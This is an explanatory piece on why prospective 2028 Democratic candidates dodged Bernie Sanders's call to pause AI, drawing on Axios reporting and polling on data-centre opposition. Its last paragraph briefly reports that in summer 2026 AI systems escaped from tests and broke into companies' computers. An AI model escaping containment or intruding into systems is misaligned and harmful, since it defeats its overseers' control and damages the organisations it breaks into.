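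In August 2026, Axios reporters asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). Only one answered directly, none endorsed the call, and about half did not reply, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom. Almost nobody criticised Sanders either. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?" His own answer was about permits and the electricity supply, which bear on data centres rather than on what Sanders had proposed.

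The candidates did not explain themselves, so their reasons can only be inferred. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought the party "overly cautious" and guessed that some were waiting for the midterm results. Axios had also asked whether regulation might make America lose the AI race, and a candidate who backed a pause would have had to answer that question in interviews. The polls gave them little reason to take that risk. In the AI Policy Institute's June report, Democrats preferred guardrails to a ban by 64% to 26%.

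Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that opposition to data centres had risen from 42% to 63% between December 2025 and July 2026. Candidates in that year's elections responded quickly. The Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, for example, backed a one-year moratorium. Ocasio-Cortez led the moratorium bill in the House, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting AI itself.

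Sanders's supporters can point out that most Democrats also rejected the data-centre moratorium when he first proposed it in late 2025. Carlson feared that a Republican such as JD Vance might take up the issue first and make Democrats look slow. But voters turned against data centres as companies proposed to build them nearby and power bills became an issue, and training a model has no such effect on a neighbourhood. A pause may not win votes in the same way until there is a visible accident. In summer 2026, AI systems escaped from tests and broke into companies' computers, but leading Democrats had not changed their positions by the end of August.
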